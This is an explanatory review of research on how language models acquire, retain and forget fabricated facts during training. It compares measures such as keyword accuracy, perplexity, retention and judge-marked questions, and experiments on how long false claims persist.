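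Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, made a fairer comparison by holding the amount of text constant. They trained OLMo-2 on 36 real papers, court opinions and medical case reports, all published too late to have been in the model's earlier training data. One version of the model was trained on each original repeatedly, and another on the original and nine paraphrases. Two more were trained on each document rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page, one with the original and its paraphrases and one without. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter model, in an experiment that closely followed its original pretraining.

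| Training text | Accuracy on stated facts | Accuracy on inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and rewrites | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Explaining a fact in different ways taught more than repeating or paraphrasing it. This supports the idea that varied documents teach better than a plain list, at least for larger models. The benefit was small in a model with one billion parameters. The best training text also depends on the test. When Lee and colleagues measured the probability of exact phrases from the originals, the model trained only on rewrites did worse than the one trained on repeated originals. Keyword tests on a KCF are closer to this exact-phrase measurement.

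A more serious problem with FictionalQA is that almost all of a model's improvement on its questions can come from something other than knowledge of the particular events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found this by using the event split to test Llama-3.1-8B on events it had never seen. The model improved by 13.4 percentage points (from 31.9% to 45.3%) on questions about the events in its training data, and by 12.9 points (from 30.5% to 43.4%) on questions about the other events.

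The model seems to have learned what answers in FictionalQA tend to look like. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and the model often chose it before training. Learning to reject it accounts for 26% of the questions about trained events that the model newly got right, and 30% of those about unseen events. A model trained only on web text did not improve in this way, so the invented documents were responsible. This weakens the result about fictsheets, because the documents' advantage may have been in teaching the general style of the answers rather than the facts.

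### Choices in building a new set

Short facts are the easiest to score. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes invented people by employer, birth city, citizenship and language, each with one correct answer. Longer texts allow more rewording and can contain a network of claims, but their keywords are not independent tests. For example, once a model has read that mammals came to Earth from another planet, the word "colonists" is easier to predict.

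The plausibility of invented facts also affects how much existing knowledge a model forgets. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports an experiment in which a model learned a million invented facts, each linking a made-up place to a country. The model's accuracy on real facts fell by 38 to 41 percentage points when the places had realistic names, and by about 4 when they had random identification codes. The model learned the new facts perfectly in both cases, so how well it learned them doesn't explain the difference. In a further test with several kinds of names, the model forgot more when it represented the invented places more like real cities. A researcher who wants to study damage to existing knowledge may therefore need realistic names, while one who only wants to study learning could avoid much of the damage by using codes.

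The number of rewordings a set needs is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues compared training on one sentence in two fixed formats with training on 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. The share of answers that stated the fact without correctly answering the question fell from 26 to 28% with the repeated sentence to 3 to 4% with the varied examples. Training for longer on the repeated sentence didn't reliably help with questions that required the model to use the fact. However, training on 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact reduced that share from 27.4% to 5.4%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on showing the model any consequences.

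Two dozen varied examples may therefore be enough for a single fact, although O'Neill and colleagues trained on one fact at a time with a batch size of one. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases helped mainly with small batches, so the 200 rewordings may have helped more in the 2024 experiments, which used minibatches of two, than they would in a normal pretraining run.

Researchers can match controls more easily when they write them together with the claims. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, the answers about invented people never begin with the same token as the answers for the older facts being tested, so the researchers can tell from the first token alone when the model gives a new answer to an old question. They also left out old facts whose answers appeared in the question, because a model can copy those answers without remembering anything.

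Finally, the test questions should not repeat the training text. O'Neill and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write the training examples and the test questions in separate calls, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes tests with phrasings that don't appear in the training data. Neither Outlandish set includes questions about its claims. A model trained on the 2025 compass text might complete "the direction of the nearest" with "haggis" and still answer "north" when asked where a compass points.

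## How is it measured whether the model has learned or forgotten a fact?

Researchers test whether a model has learned or forgotten a claim in two main ways: they measure the probabilities of its keywords, and they ask questions about it. This made-up claim can illustrate both:

"It has been newly discovered that bridges hatch from copper eggs, which otters bury in cheese."

The table gives made-up probabilities for its four keywords. Each is the probability of the keyword once the model has read everything before it.

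| Keyword | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| hatch | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| copper | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| eggs | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| cheese | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

"Eggs" starts much higher than the others because the model has just read "hatch from copper".

### Next-token accuracy and perplexity

Next-token accuracy is the share of keywords that the model ranks first, ahead of every other token:

accuracy = keywords ranked first ÷ number of keywords.

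If each keyword is less probable than some other word before training, the accuracy is 0%. After training it is 100%, because a word with a probability of 0.5 is either the most probable word or tied with one other.

With four keywords, accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the probability of "eggs" falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and that of "shells" rises to 0.31, accuracy drops by 25 points. A further fall for "eggs" to 0.01 doesn't change accuracy. Sun and colleagues note that accuracy on the 2024 Outlandish set moves in steps for this reason. A sudden drop in one of their graphs may therefore reflect a small change in the probability of one word.

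Keyword perplexity uses the probabilities themselves, so it changes smoothly. For n keywords with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

PPL = exp[−(1/n)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)],

which is the exponential of the average loss on the keywords. Before training, the four losses are 6.91, 4.61, 2.30 and 9.21. Their average is 5.756, which gives a perplexity of about 316. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 316 equally likely tokens each time. After training, the average loss is 0.458 and the perplexity is about 1.6. A perfect score would be 1.

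Perplexity is an average, so it may not show which keywords the model has learned. If three keywords have a probability of 0.8 and "cheese" is still at 0.0001, the perplexity is about 12. It is also about 12 if all four have a probability of 0.085. Accuracy would be 75% in the first case and possibly 0% in the second, so it helps that Sun and colleagues report both measures.

In both measures, the model is also given the correct text up to each keyword, even where it would have written something else, a method called teacher forcing. When the model is tested on "eggs", it has been given "hatch" and "copper". If the trained model wrote the sentence itself, picking words according to their probabilities, it would produce all four keywords at most 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% of the time.

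Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this kind of help can inflate results. They used editing methods such as ROME to write correct answers into models, then compared the tests common in editing research with a more realistic one. On their own dataset, the average success rate was about 96% with the usual test and 39% with the realistic one. In separate experiments on Llama-3-8B, they changed one part of the test at a time. When the model had to continue from its own words instead of the correct ones, ROME's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1%. Letting the model decide when to stop, instead of cutting it off at the length of the correct answer, reduced the score more, from 78.3% to 55.6%. Models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false.

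A good keyword score is therefore evidence that the model has retained something from the training text, but weaker evidence that it will state the claim in a conversation.

### Memorization and priming scores

For the 2025 Outlandish set, Sun and colleagues compare the probability of a text's final keyword before and after training. The memorization score is the ratio of the two in the original context:

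S_mem = P_after(keyword | original context) ÷ P_before(keyword | original context).

For "cheese", the score is the final probability divided by the starting probability, or 0.8/0.0001 = 8,000. For "eggs", it is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Much of this difference comes from the starting probabilities. No probability can exceed 1, so the score for "eggs" could never be higher than 10, while the score for "cheese" could reach 10,000. A researcher also has to look at the final probability to find out how well the model now predicts a word.

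The priming score is the average of the same ratio over m unrelated test prefixes:

S_prime = (1/m) Σ [P_after(keyword | prefix) ÷ P_before(keyword | prefix)].

Here are four possible prefixes for "cheese":

| Prefix | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was made from" | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2 |
| "For breakfast the children ate" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| "The bread was baked with" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
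| "The main ingredient of lemonade is" | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 500 |

The priming score is (2 + 1 + 1.5 + 500)/4, or about 126. Without the lemonade prefix, it would be 1.5. After training, the model would still complete that prefix with "cheese" only once in 2,000 attempts. The largest change in probability is for the bread prefix, where the probability of "cheese" rises by one percentage point. A high priming score can therefore come from a single context in which the keyword was almost impossible before training and is still very unlikely afterward.

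Sun and colleagues analyse the logarithm of the priming score, which reduces the influence of extreme texts. This doesn't solve the problem of extreme prefixes, because the researchers take the logarithm after averaging. In the example, the base-10 logarithm of the score is 2.1, while the average of the four logarithms is only 0.8. They also checked the scores by having the model generate ten tokens after each prefix and counting how often the keyword appeared. The keyword appeared more often when scores were higher, so the effect is noticeable in generated text.

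Both scores track only one exact word. If the trained model started using the word "cheddar" everywhere, the score for "cheese" might not change. Sun and colleagues leave synonyms and related terms to future work. The scores also include any effects of training on the ordinary texts in each minibatch. Training a second copy of the model on those texts alone would show how large these effects are.

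### Retention

Retention is the share of the gain in log-probability that remains after further training. Chang and colleagues, who call it retainability, define it as

R = (ℓ_now − ℓ_before) ÷ (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before),

where ℓ is the log-probability of a chosen word or phrase. For instance, the test might be whether the model completes "Otters hide the eggs of bridges in" with "cheese". If the log-probability of "cheese" rises from −10 to −2 and later falls to −4.5, then

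R = (−4.5 + 10) ÷ (−2 + 10) = 5.5/8, or about 69%.

This figure suggests that the model has kept most of what it learned, but the probability of "cheese" has fallen from 0.135 to 0.011, a loss of more than 90%. That is still about 245 times as high as before training. All three figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether a researcher wants to know what the model is likely to write or whether the training has left any trace.

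The peak usually comes a little after the model sees the text, because optimizers such as Adam carry over part of each gradient into later updates. Chang and colleagues use the highest value in the 50 steps after the last injection. With their settings, the part carried over shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of its original size by the end of that window.

Retention becomes meaningless when the model has learned almost nothing. If the log-probability rises from −10 to −9.9 and unrelated training later pushes it to −9.5, retention is 0.5/0.1, or 500%. Chang and colleagues remove such outliers with a statistical rule. O'Neill and colleagues, who use a similar measure, include a fact only if training raised its log-probability by more than 0.05. Even without extreme values, a model that keeps 90% of a tiny gain may be left with less than one that keeps half of a large gain. Chang and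 colleagues therefore also report the immediate gain from each injection, which they call effectivity. If the rise from −10 to −2 came from a single injection, that injection's effectivity would be 8.

### Asking questions

Keyword measures can't show whether a model can use a claim. O'Neill and colleagues test this with several types of question, four of which are shown in the table with the bridges as the example. They also ask how the invented fact differs from common knowledge.

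| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What do bridges hatch from? | Copper eggs |
| Paraphrase | What does a bridge emerge from at birth? | A copper egg |
| Application | A town wants to hatch a bridge. What should it buy? | A copper egg |
| Composition | Would a magnet pick up a bridge's egg? | No, because copper isn't magnetic |

The composition question is the hardest because the model has to combine the claim with something it already knew. Chang and colleagues similarly distinguish between the original wording, paraphrases and combinations of several sentences, but they measure the log-probability of a missing phrase instead of marking an answer. In their experiments, each injection raised this log-probability most for the original wording and least for the combinations.

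O'Neill and colleagues mark every answer twice. Strict marking requires the conclusion that the question asks for. Lenient marking also accepts an answer that states the relevant fact without answering the question. If the model responds to the magnet question with "Bridges hatch from copper eggs", it is right under lenient marking and wrong under strict marking. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy gap:

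accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy.

If 70 of 100 answers pass lenient marking and 44 pass strict marking, the gap is 26 points. O'Neill and colleagues found a gap of this size after training on one repeated sentence. It means that the model can often recite a fact it can't use. A lucky guess, such as "no" to the magnet question, can still pass strict marking.

Marking thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, mark them. Simpler methods count the words an answer shares with the correct one, but a wrong answer can share most of them. For example, "Bridges hatch from golden eggs" shares four of its five words with "Bridges hatch from copper eggs". Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) warn in *OpenUnlearning* that a model can score well on word overlap by matching parts of the answer unrelated to the fact.

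Judges make mistakes too. *REMem* (2026) compared a judge's marks with human ones on 100 answers from a test of long-term memory, and the two agreed on 93. The judge accepted five of the 29 wrong answers and rejected two of the 71 right ones. At that rate, it would mark about 17% of answers correct even if the model had completely forgotten the fact. Short factual answers are probably easier to mark, since the wrong answers the judge accepted involved incomplete lists and reasoning about time. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested short factual answers and also found 93% agreement, but its judge's mistakes were mostly rejections of right answers. These errors matter less when comparing two models with the same judge than when the score itself has to be accurate.

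With a KCF, marking answers only as right or wrong loses information, because a model that no longer gives the false claim may have gone back to the true answer or may be producing nonsense. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes a judge that sorts several sampled answers into those that agree with the altered training text, those that agree with the original fact and those that agree with neither. In one example, the altered text changes the exchange where Apple's shares trade from NASDAQ to the New York Stock Exchange.

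### When the measures disagree

The table shows how four different states of a model could affect the scores.

| State of the model | Keyword accuracy | Retention | Lenient marking | Strict marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It recites the claim but can't use it | High | High | High | Low |
| Other words have just overtaken the keywords | Low | Fairly high | Low | Low |
| It gives the claim only in other words | Possibly low | Possibly low | High | High |
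| It links the keywords but ignores the word "not" | High | High | High | Possibly high |

O'Neill and colleagues found many cases like the second one. They taught a model 20 invented facts in sequence, repeating one sentence for each, and repeated the experiment three times. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact by the end under strict marking. Yet a sentence stating the fact had kept a median of 69% of its gain in log-probability. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later. Newer facts had apparently replaced the earlier ones in the model's answers without erasing them, although O'Neill and colleagues note that they didn't show the model could recover the earlier facts.

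Sok and colleagues asked 16 models questions about real facts and tested whether supplying the first token of the correct answer would fix their errors. This hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token made the models less accurate. The hint fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which the correct token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has forgotten a fact when the correct token ranked just below its first choice.

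The hint may also give the answer away. Sok and colleagues excluded one-token answers from their main results because the hint would have been the whole answer, but the first part of a longer name can also narrow the choice considerably. This should be less of a problem with invented names, since a model that had never seen "Hoibalbali" would be unlikely to complete it from its first few letters.

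Ordinary test sentences can also prompt the right answer from a model that hasn't learned the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that replacing "is" with "is not" in a test sentence had little effect on edited models. Such a model might complete both "Bridges hatch from" and "Bridges do not hatch from" with "copper eggs". It would pass a keyword test because it had linked the words. The usual tests of editing can't detect this because they have no negated questions.

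A more general test of a measure is whether it distinguishes models that have seen a set of facts from models that haven't. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on data that included facts about invented authors from TOFU and 30 on similar data without those facts. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) used the same design to compare 20 measures. Each measure's score is the chance that it ranks a random model from the first group above a random one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

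| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Truth ratio (correct answers compared with wrong ones) | 0.947 |
| Exact memorization (similar to next-token accuracy) | 0.817 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.816 |
| Word overlap | 0.722 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.707 |

The only measure to beat the truth ratio, at 0.971, examines the model's internal activity. Accuracy and probability performed about equally, and each would rank the wrong model higher in nearly one pair out of five. The truth ratio probably does better because it compares the correct answer with plausible wrong ones. Training on similar texts can make every answer in the right style more likely, as happened with FictionalQA, and comparing answers cancels out much of that effect.

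## How long does a fabricated fact last as training continues?

Sun and colleagues found that a model can still predict some of a KCF's keywords 10,000 training steps after it last saw the claim. O'Neill and colleagues later taught a model twenty invented facts one after another, and it could then answer only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen. Much of the difference comes from how the models were exposed to the facts and what they trained on afterward.

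### KCFs after 10,000 steps

In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues presented 200 reworded versions of a KCF while finetuning PaLM-8B on Alpaca, either all at the beginning or at regular intervals over 5,000 steps. Each version replaced one of the two texts in a minibatch. With both schedules, the model retained part of the claim through another 10,000 steps of training without it.

They also tried presenting a KCF only 50 or 10 times. Whether the model had seen the claim 10, 50 or 200 times, it forgot quickly at first and then much more slowly, and still ranked some of the keywords first after 10,000 steps. With two texts per step, the model trained on about 20,000 texts in that time, so ten presentations were a tiny part of its training data.

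In another experiment, the KCF appeared at a steady rate during finetuning. One presentation every 1,200 minibatches was enough for the model to predict every keyword. Perplexity dropped at each presentation, and the drop lasted until the next one. No reported run is longer than 15,000 steps, so the model can have been shown the claim only about a dozen times.

KCFs also lasted in PaLM models with 128 million to 24 billion parameters, in Google's Gemma-2B, and during finetuning on two other datasets, Flan and SuperGLUE. They lasted longer than their mundane and jumbled versions.

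These results are good evidence that a model can remember a KCF for about 10,000 steps of finetuning. The paper's abstract says models remember KCFs for "tens of thousands of training steps", but the runs in the paper last 10,000 to 15,000 steps, and the 15,000 figure probably includes 5,000 steps during which the model was still seeing the KCF.

A bigger problem is that the KCF made up half of every minibatch in which it appeared. Sun and colleagues tried minibatches of up to 32 texts, but only with a one-billion-parameter model. Even at 32 texts, the KCF's share was about 3%, while in pretraining it would usually be far below 1%. Small minibatches also mean that 10,000 steps cover only about 20,000 texts, which a pretraining run with 2,048 texts per batch gets through in ten steps.

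### Forgetting during pretraining

Chang and colleagues measured forgetting under conditions much closer to normal pretraining, when models acquire most of their knowledge. They inserted 120 invented passages into OLMo's pretraining. The model saw 40 of them once, 40 ten times in the same words, and 40 ten times in different words. This phase lasted 1,000 steps, and the model then trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary pretraining data, with about four million tokens per step throughout.

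Each passage had 15 test sentences: five copied from it, five paraphrased, and five that combined information from several sentences. Repeating a passage word for word raised the log-probability of the test sentences more than rewording it did, even for the paraphrased and combined sentences, but the model also forgot faster. About 1,000 steps after the last presentation, the remaining gain was similar for repeated and reworded passages.

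Retention, the share of the gain that remains, fell roughly in a straight line when Chang and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of time. Between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak, the change is

ΔR ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂/t₁),

where a is the decay constant. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula describes logarithmic decay. If a is 0.25, the model loses 25 percentage points of retention between steps 10 and 100, another 25 between steps 100 and 1,000, and another 25 between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

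A curve like this looks flat after a while. With the same decay constant, the model loses 7.5 points between steps 5 and 10, and another 7.5 between steps 5,000 and 10,000. Forgetting may therefore have slowed rather than stopped during the plateau in the KCF experiments. A slow decline may also not show up in keyword accuracy, which changes only in jumps.

The table shows how many points of retention OLMo-7B lost for each tenfold increase in steps. The model started from the middle of three saved copies, the one trained on 500 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048.

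| Test sentence | Same words, 2,048 | Reworded, 2,048 | Same words, 128 | Reworded, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 25 | 21 | 31 | 31 |
| Paraphrased | 25 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Combined | 20 | 15 | 26 | 26 |

The model forgot the combined information most slowly, although it had also improved the least on it. Rewording slowed forgetting with the large batches but not with the small ones, so the 200 rewordings may have done little to make KCFs last in minibatches of two.

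Chang and colleagues extended the lines to estimate when the gain would disappear completely. For copied sentences and large batches, they estimated that it would last about 105 billion tokens (25,000 steps) after repetition in the same words and 234 billion tokens (56,000 steps) after rewording. They measured forgetting for only 1,500 steps, so a small change in the slope would move these estimates by thousands of steps.

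The idea behind the estimates is still useful. If a fact appears so rarely that the model loses each gain before the next appearance, the model never learns it, however long training lasts. If the fact appears more often, each gain adds to what remains of the last. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between appearances at which the model can still learn a fact, and suggest that it explains why models know so little about obscure subjects. A false claim would also have to recur within this threshold, as the KCF that appeared once every 1,200 minibatches evidently did.

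### Why a flat result can hide forgetting

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) found in a large experiment that a model remembered texts from near the beginning and near the end of training almost equally well, even though it had forgotten a great deal. A model that forgets over time should remember the later texts better.

Banaei and colleagues were studying membership inference, which means working out whether a model was trained on a particular document. They used the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, had published the data order, so the researchers could repeat the stage exactly, apart from the documents they inserted. They could then compare the result with the institute's own model, which was trained without those documents.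 Nearly all the inserted documents were real papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts. Most were new to the model, but some were edited versions of pages already in its training data.

They paired documents of similar length and difficulty and flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert. They measured the effect of training on a document as the change in its average log-probability per token minus the change for its partner. The log-probability of papers the model had not trained on rose by 0.042, more than the 0.023 that training on a paper added, because the model had trained on many similar papers. In a KCF experiment without a comparison text, researchers could mistake general familiarity with a type of text for memory of the claim.

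Banaei and colleagues checked that the documents in 4,832 of the pairs were new to the model, and they inserted one document from each of these pairs only once. At the end of training, the average effect for these pairs was 0.022, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The effect hardly depended on when the model had seen the document. From the final model alone, one would conclude that it had forgotten nothing over tens of billions of tokens.

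They also tested copies of the model saved every 1,000 updates and got very different results. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| When the model saw the document | Effect at its peak | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage. The model learned a lot from early documents, then forgot most of it. It learned less from late documents but had little training left to forget it. These effects almost exactly cancelled. They wouldn't under a different learning-rate schedule, so the flat result is weak evidence about other training runs.

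When Banaei and colleagues grouped the documents by time since exposure instead, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are probably too high, because the first saved copy came an average of 495 updates after the exposure, and the model had already forgotten some of what it learned by then.

The figures from Chang and colleagues provide a rough check on these. If retention falls by 25 points for every tenfold increase in steps, reaches zero after 25,000 steps, and is first measured about 500 steps late, the remaining shares would be about 70%, 40% and 15%. The agreement is surprisingly good given the different models, texts and learning rates, and some of it may be luck. But both experiments suggest that a model loses most of what it gains from a text within several thousand steps of pretraining.

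The small effect that remains can survive later training, in which developers finetune a pretrained model on examples of good answers, then train it on human preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. Banaei and colleagues put both models through this whole process and found that 89% of the average effect remained. However, the effect on individual documents before this training only weakly predicted the effect afterward, with a correlation of 0.32.

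### Learning one fact after another

O'Neill and colleagues tested how well a model retains a fabricated fact when all the later training is on other new facts. They taught Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, twenty invented facts one after another. For each fact, they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and merged them into the model before starting on the next fact. They used 24 training steps per fact, so even the first fact was followed by only 456 more steps.

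After being taught the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen when each fact had been taught by repeating one sentence, and 46% when each had been taught with 24 varied examples. A repeat with different invented facts gave 2.9% and 36.8%. When the model was instead trained to match the answers of a copy that had the fact in its prompt, accuracy on the earlier facts was between 13% and 31%, depending on the version. Varied examples with written answers therefore worked best.

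O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples help because they teach each fact more thoroughly. They taught a model one original fact, then ten others, and varied the two parts of the training separately, repeating this for 24 original facts. The table shows how often the model answered questions about the original fact correctly at the end.

| How they taught the original fact | Later facts: repeated sentences | Later facts: varied examples |
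|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The method used to teach the later facts made a difference of almost 38 percentage points, while the method used to teach the original fact made no clear difference. If the model then trained on ten repeated sentences, a well-taught fact was retained no better than a badly taught one.

The reason may be the size of the weight changes rather than variety itself. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, and larger changes usually cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for this. A researcher could do so by stopping the training on repeated sentences once the weights had changed as much as they did with varied examples.

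The training also damaged the model more generally. After training on varied examples of twenty facts, its score on a small set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62%. But when O'Neill and colleagues put the twenty facts back in the prompt, the model answered 77% of the harder questions about them. It could still use the facts when they were in the prompt, so general damage can't be the main reason it failed to answer without them.

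The facts had not disappeared from the weights either. Facts kept a median of 69% of their gain in log-probability even when the model failed every question about them (see the previous section).

### How new facts can hide old ones

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* offers a possible explanation. In its main experiment, a small model learned about two groups of invented people. All of group A's details, such as hometowns and employers, came from one half of a list of possible answers, and all of group B's came from the other half. The model then trained only on new people, whose details came from group B's half.

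The model soon became unable to answer questions about group A, before it had learned much about the new people. As it learned the new facts, it recovered many of the old ones, although it was never trained on group A again. After that, it slowly forgot them. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, the model forgot both groups slowly, with no sudden loss.

To explain this, the researchers built a simpler model in which each question is a vector

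k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e,

where μ is a part that all the questions share, e is a part specific to one question, and α sets the size of the shared part. At first, the model's internal representation h of an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

dh/dt = −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the particular old fact. All the old facts therefore move together, toward the kind of answer that the new facts have in common. They remain distinct from one another, but the new answers now outscore the correct ones.

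The network rescales its representations to a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves less room for what is specific to each fact. Once the model has to tell the new people apart, the shared shift is no longer useful and training reverses much of it, which explains the recovery. The slow forgetting at the end comes from changes specific to each fact, which keep building up.

The researchers tested this by subtracting the average change in the model's output scores for group A. This removed the sudden loss and left only the slow decline. They also finetuned OLMo 2 1B on invented people and tracked facts from CounterFact that it already knew, which disappeared and came back in the same way. When the new facts were about real products, whose names often hint at the manufacturer, the old facts didn't come back on their own, but most returned when the researchers removed a single direction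 from the change to each weight matrix.

This explanation fits what happened to the twenty facts. Each repeated sentence would push the model toward giving one new answer to almost any question, so the earlier facts would remain in the weights but the model couldn't recall them. Nobody has shown that this happened in O'Neill and colleagues' models, though. They taught one fact at a time, while the explanation was developed for many new facts learned together.

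### When later training leaves the fact alone

The Alpaca data in the KCF experiments is a mix of ordinary queries and responses, and little in it would change what a model predicts after "mammals originate from the planet". *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared this kind of unrelated training with training that directly contradicts a false claim.

Researchers taught Qwen models false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In one experiment, they continued training for 2,048 updates on data that left out the countries with false capitals. The number of prompts answered with the false capital increased in all three runs, from 121 to 146 out of 165 overall. Continued training on the true capitals, however, suppressed the false ones. In a version of the experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, 2,048 corrective updates made the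 models prefer the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons.

The false answer may have become more common without further exposure because the extra training made the models more likely to give a short factual answer of any kind. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* gives this explanation for a similar small rise for old facts at the beginning of finetuning. The models also had heavy initial exposure to the false capitals. In Tian and Rizoiu's main experiments with small Qwen models, false statements made up about 21% or 35% of the training tokens, much more than in any realistic dataset.

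Some parts of a claim can also last longer than others. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, while 183 faced legal action of some kind. Partway through training, 22 of 48 replies about how many people had been charged gave the number 183. At the end of training, only 3 of 48 did. Most of the replies that changed gave 133, which is still far too high.

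At the end of training, 15 of the models' 36 longer answers also still included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, and only seven of those 15 gave the number 183. For models trained on neutral text, one answer in 36 included the claim. Those models also often gave 133 as the number of people charged, so that error didn't come only from the posts. Testing only whether the models could produce "183" would have missed most of what they had learned. The same could happen with a KCF. A model that no longer predicts "79" might still connect mammals with Uranus, and a model that no longer predicts any of the keywords might still retain the general idea that mammals came from space.

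### Why the results differ

The table compares the conditions in the four main experiments.

| | Sun and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Banaei and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model saw the text | 10 to 200 | 1 or 10 | Usually 1 | 24 |
| Texts per batch | 2 | 2,048 | 512 | 1 |
| Later training | 10,000 steps on queries and responses | 1,500 steps on pretraining data | Up to about 23,600 steps on pretraining data | Up to 456 steps on other invented facts |
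| Measure | Keywords ranked first | Log-probability of phrases | Log-probability of documents | Correct answers |

More exposures leave a stronger memory. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times and found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.73 for 32. With 32 copies, each token was about twice as likely as it would otherwise have been.

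Extra exposures can also make a keyword harder to forget, even once the model predicts it confidently. Suppose "Uranus" competes with one other word and starts with a probability of 0.0001, so its raw score is 9.2 below its rival's. A few presentations might raise the score to 1 above the rival's, which gives "Uranus" a probability of 0.73. If the model then loses a quarter of this gain, the probability falls to 0.18 and the other word ranks first again. With many presentations, the score might rise to 6 above the rival's, for a probability of 0.998. After losing a quarter of that gain, "Uranus" still has a probability of 0.90. Two hundred presentations, each making up half a minibatch, could easily have given the KCFs a similar margin.

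The learning rate affects both how much a model learns from a text and how quickly it forgets it. In Chang and colleagues' main experiment, the copy of OLMo-7B from late in pretraining forgot repeated passages more slowly than the earlier copies. This advantage disappeared when all the copies trained at the same learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that the learning rate was also the main influence on how much of its earlier ability a model lost during finetuning.

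One way to compare training runs is by total learning rate, the sum of the learning rate over all steps. At each step, Adam changes each parameter by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, whatever the batch size, so the total roughly indicates how far the weights can move. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) tested this with models that learn to match search queries to web pages. At the same total learning rate, models whose batch sizes differed by a factor of eight had kept the same share of what they had learned, about two-thirds.

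By this measure, the KCFs were tested more harshly than the invented passages. Ten thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 total 0.5. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with the middle copy of OLMo-7B, 1,500 steps at no more than 0.00024 total at most 0.36. These totals may not be strictly comparable across models, but a low learning rate is unlikely to be the whole reason the KCFs lasted. The number of exposures and the KCF's large share of each minibatch are more likely explanations.

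Batch size is harder to judge. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, OLMo-7B generally gained more from each exposure, since the passage made up more of the update, but it also forgot faster. Chang and colleagues estimate that it would lose its gain on copied sentences after 2.8 billion tokens with the smaller batch and 105 billion with the larger one, a 37-fold difference. But the smaller batch needs 16 times as many steps to get through the same amount of text, so the difference in steps is only 2.3-fold (about 10,750 versus 25,000). Some of the difference may come from resetting the optimizer, which Chang and colleagues did when they reduced the batch size.

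It therefore matters whether a memory's duration is given in steps or tokens, because 10,000 steps cover 20,000 texts in one experiment and 20 million in another.

Model size seems to matter less, at least above a certain minimum. The one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo forgot at similar rates, although the larger one gained more from each exposure. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that smaller models, and models with longer pretraining, forget more during finetuning because they have less spare capacity. However, its clearest example is a model with six million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the smallest PaLM model in the KCF experiments. Mixing some of the old data back into training affected forgetting more than spare capacity did.

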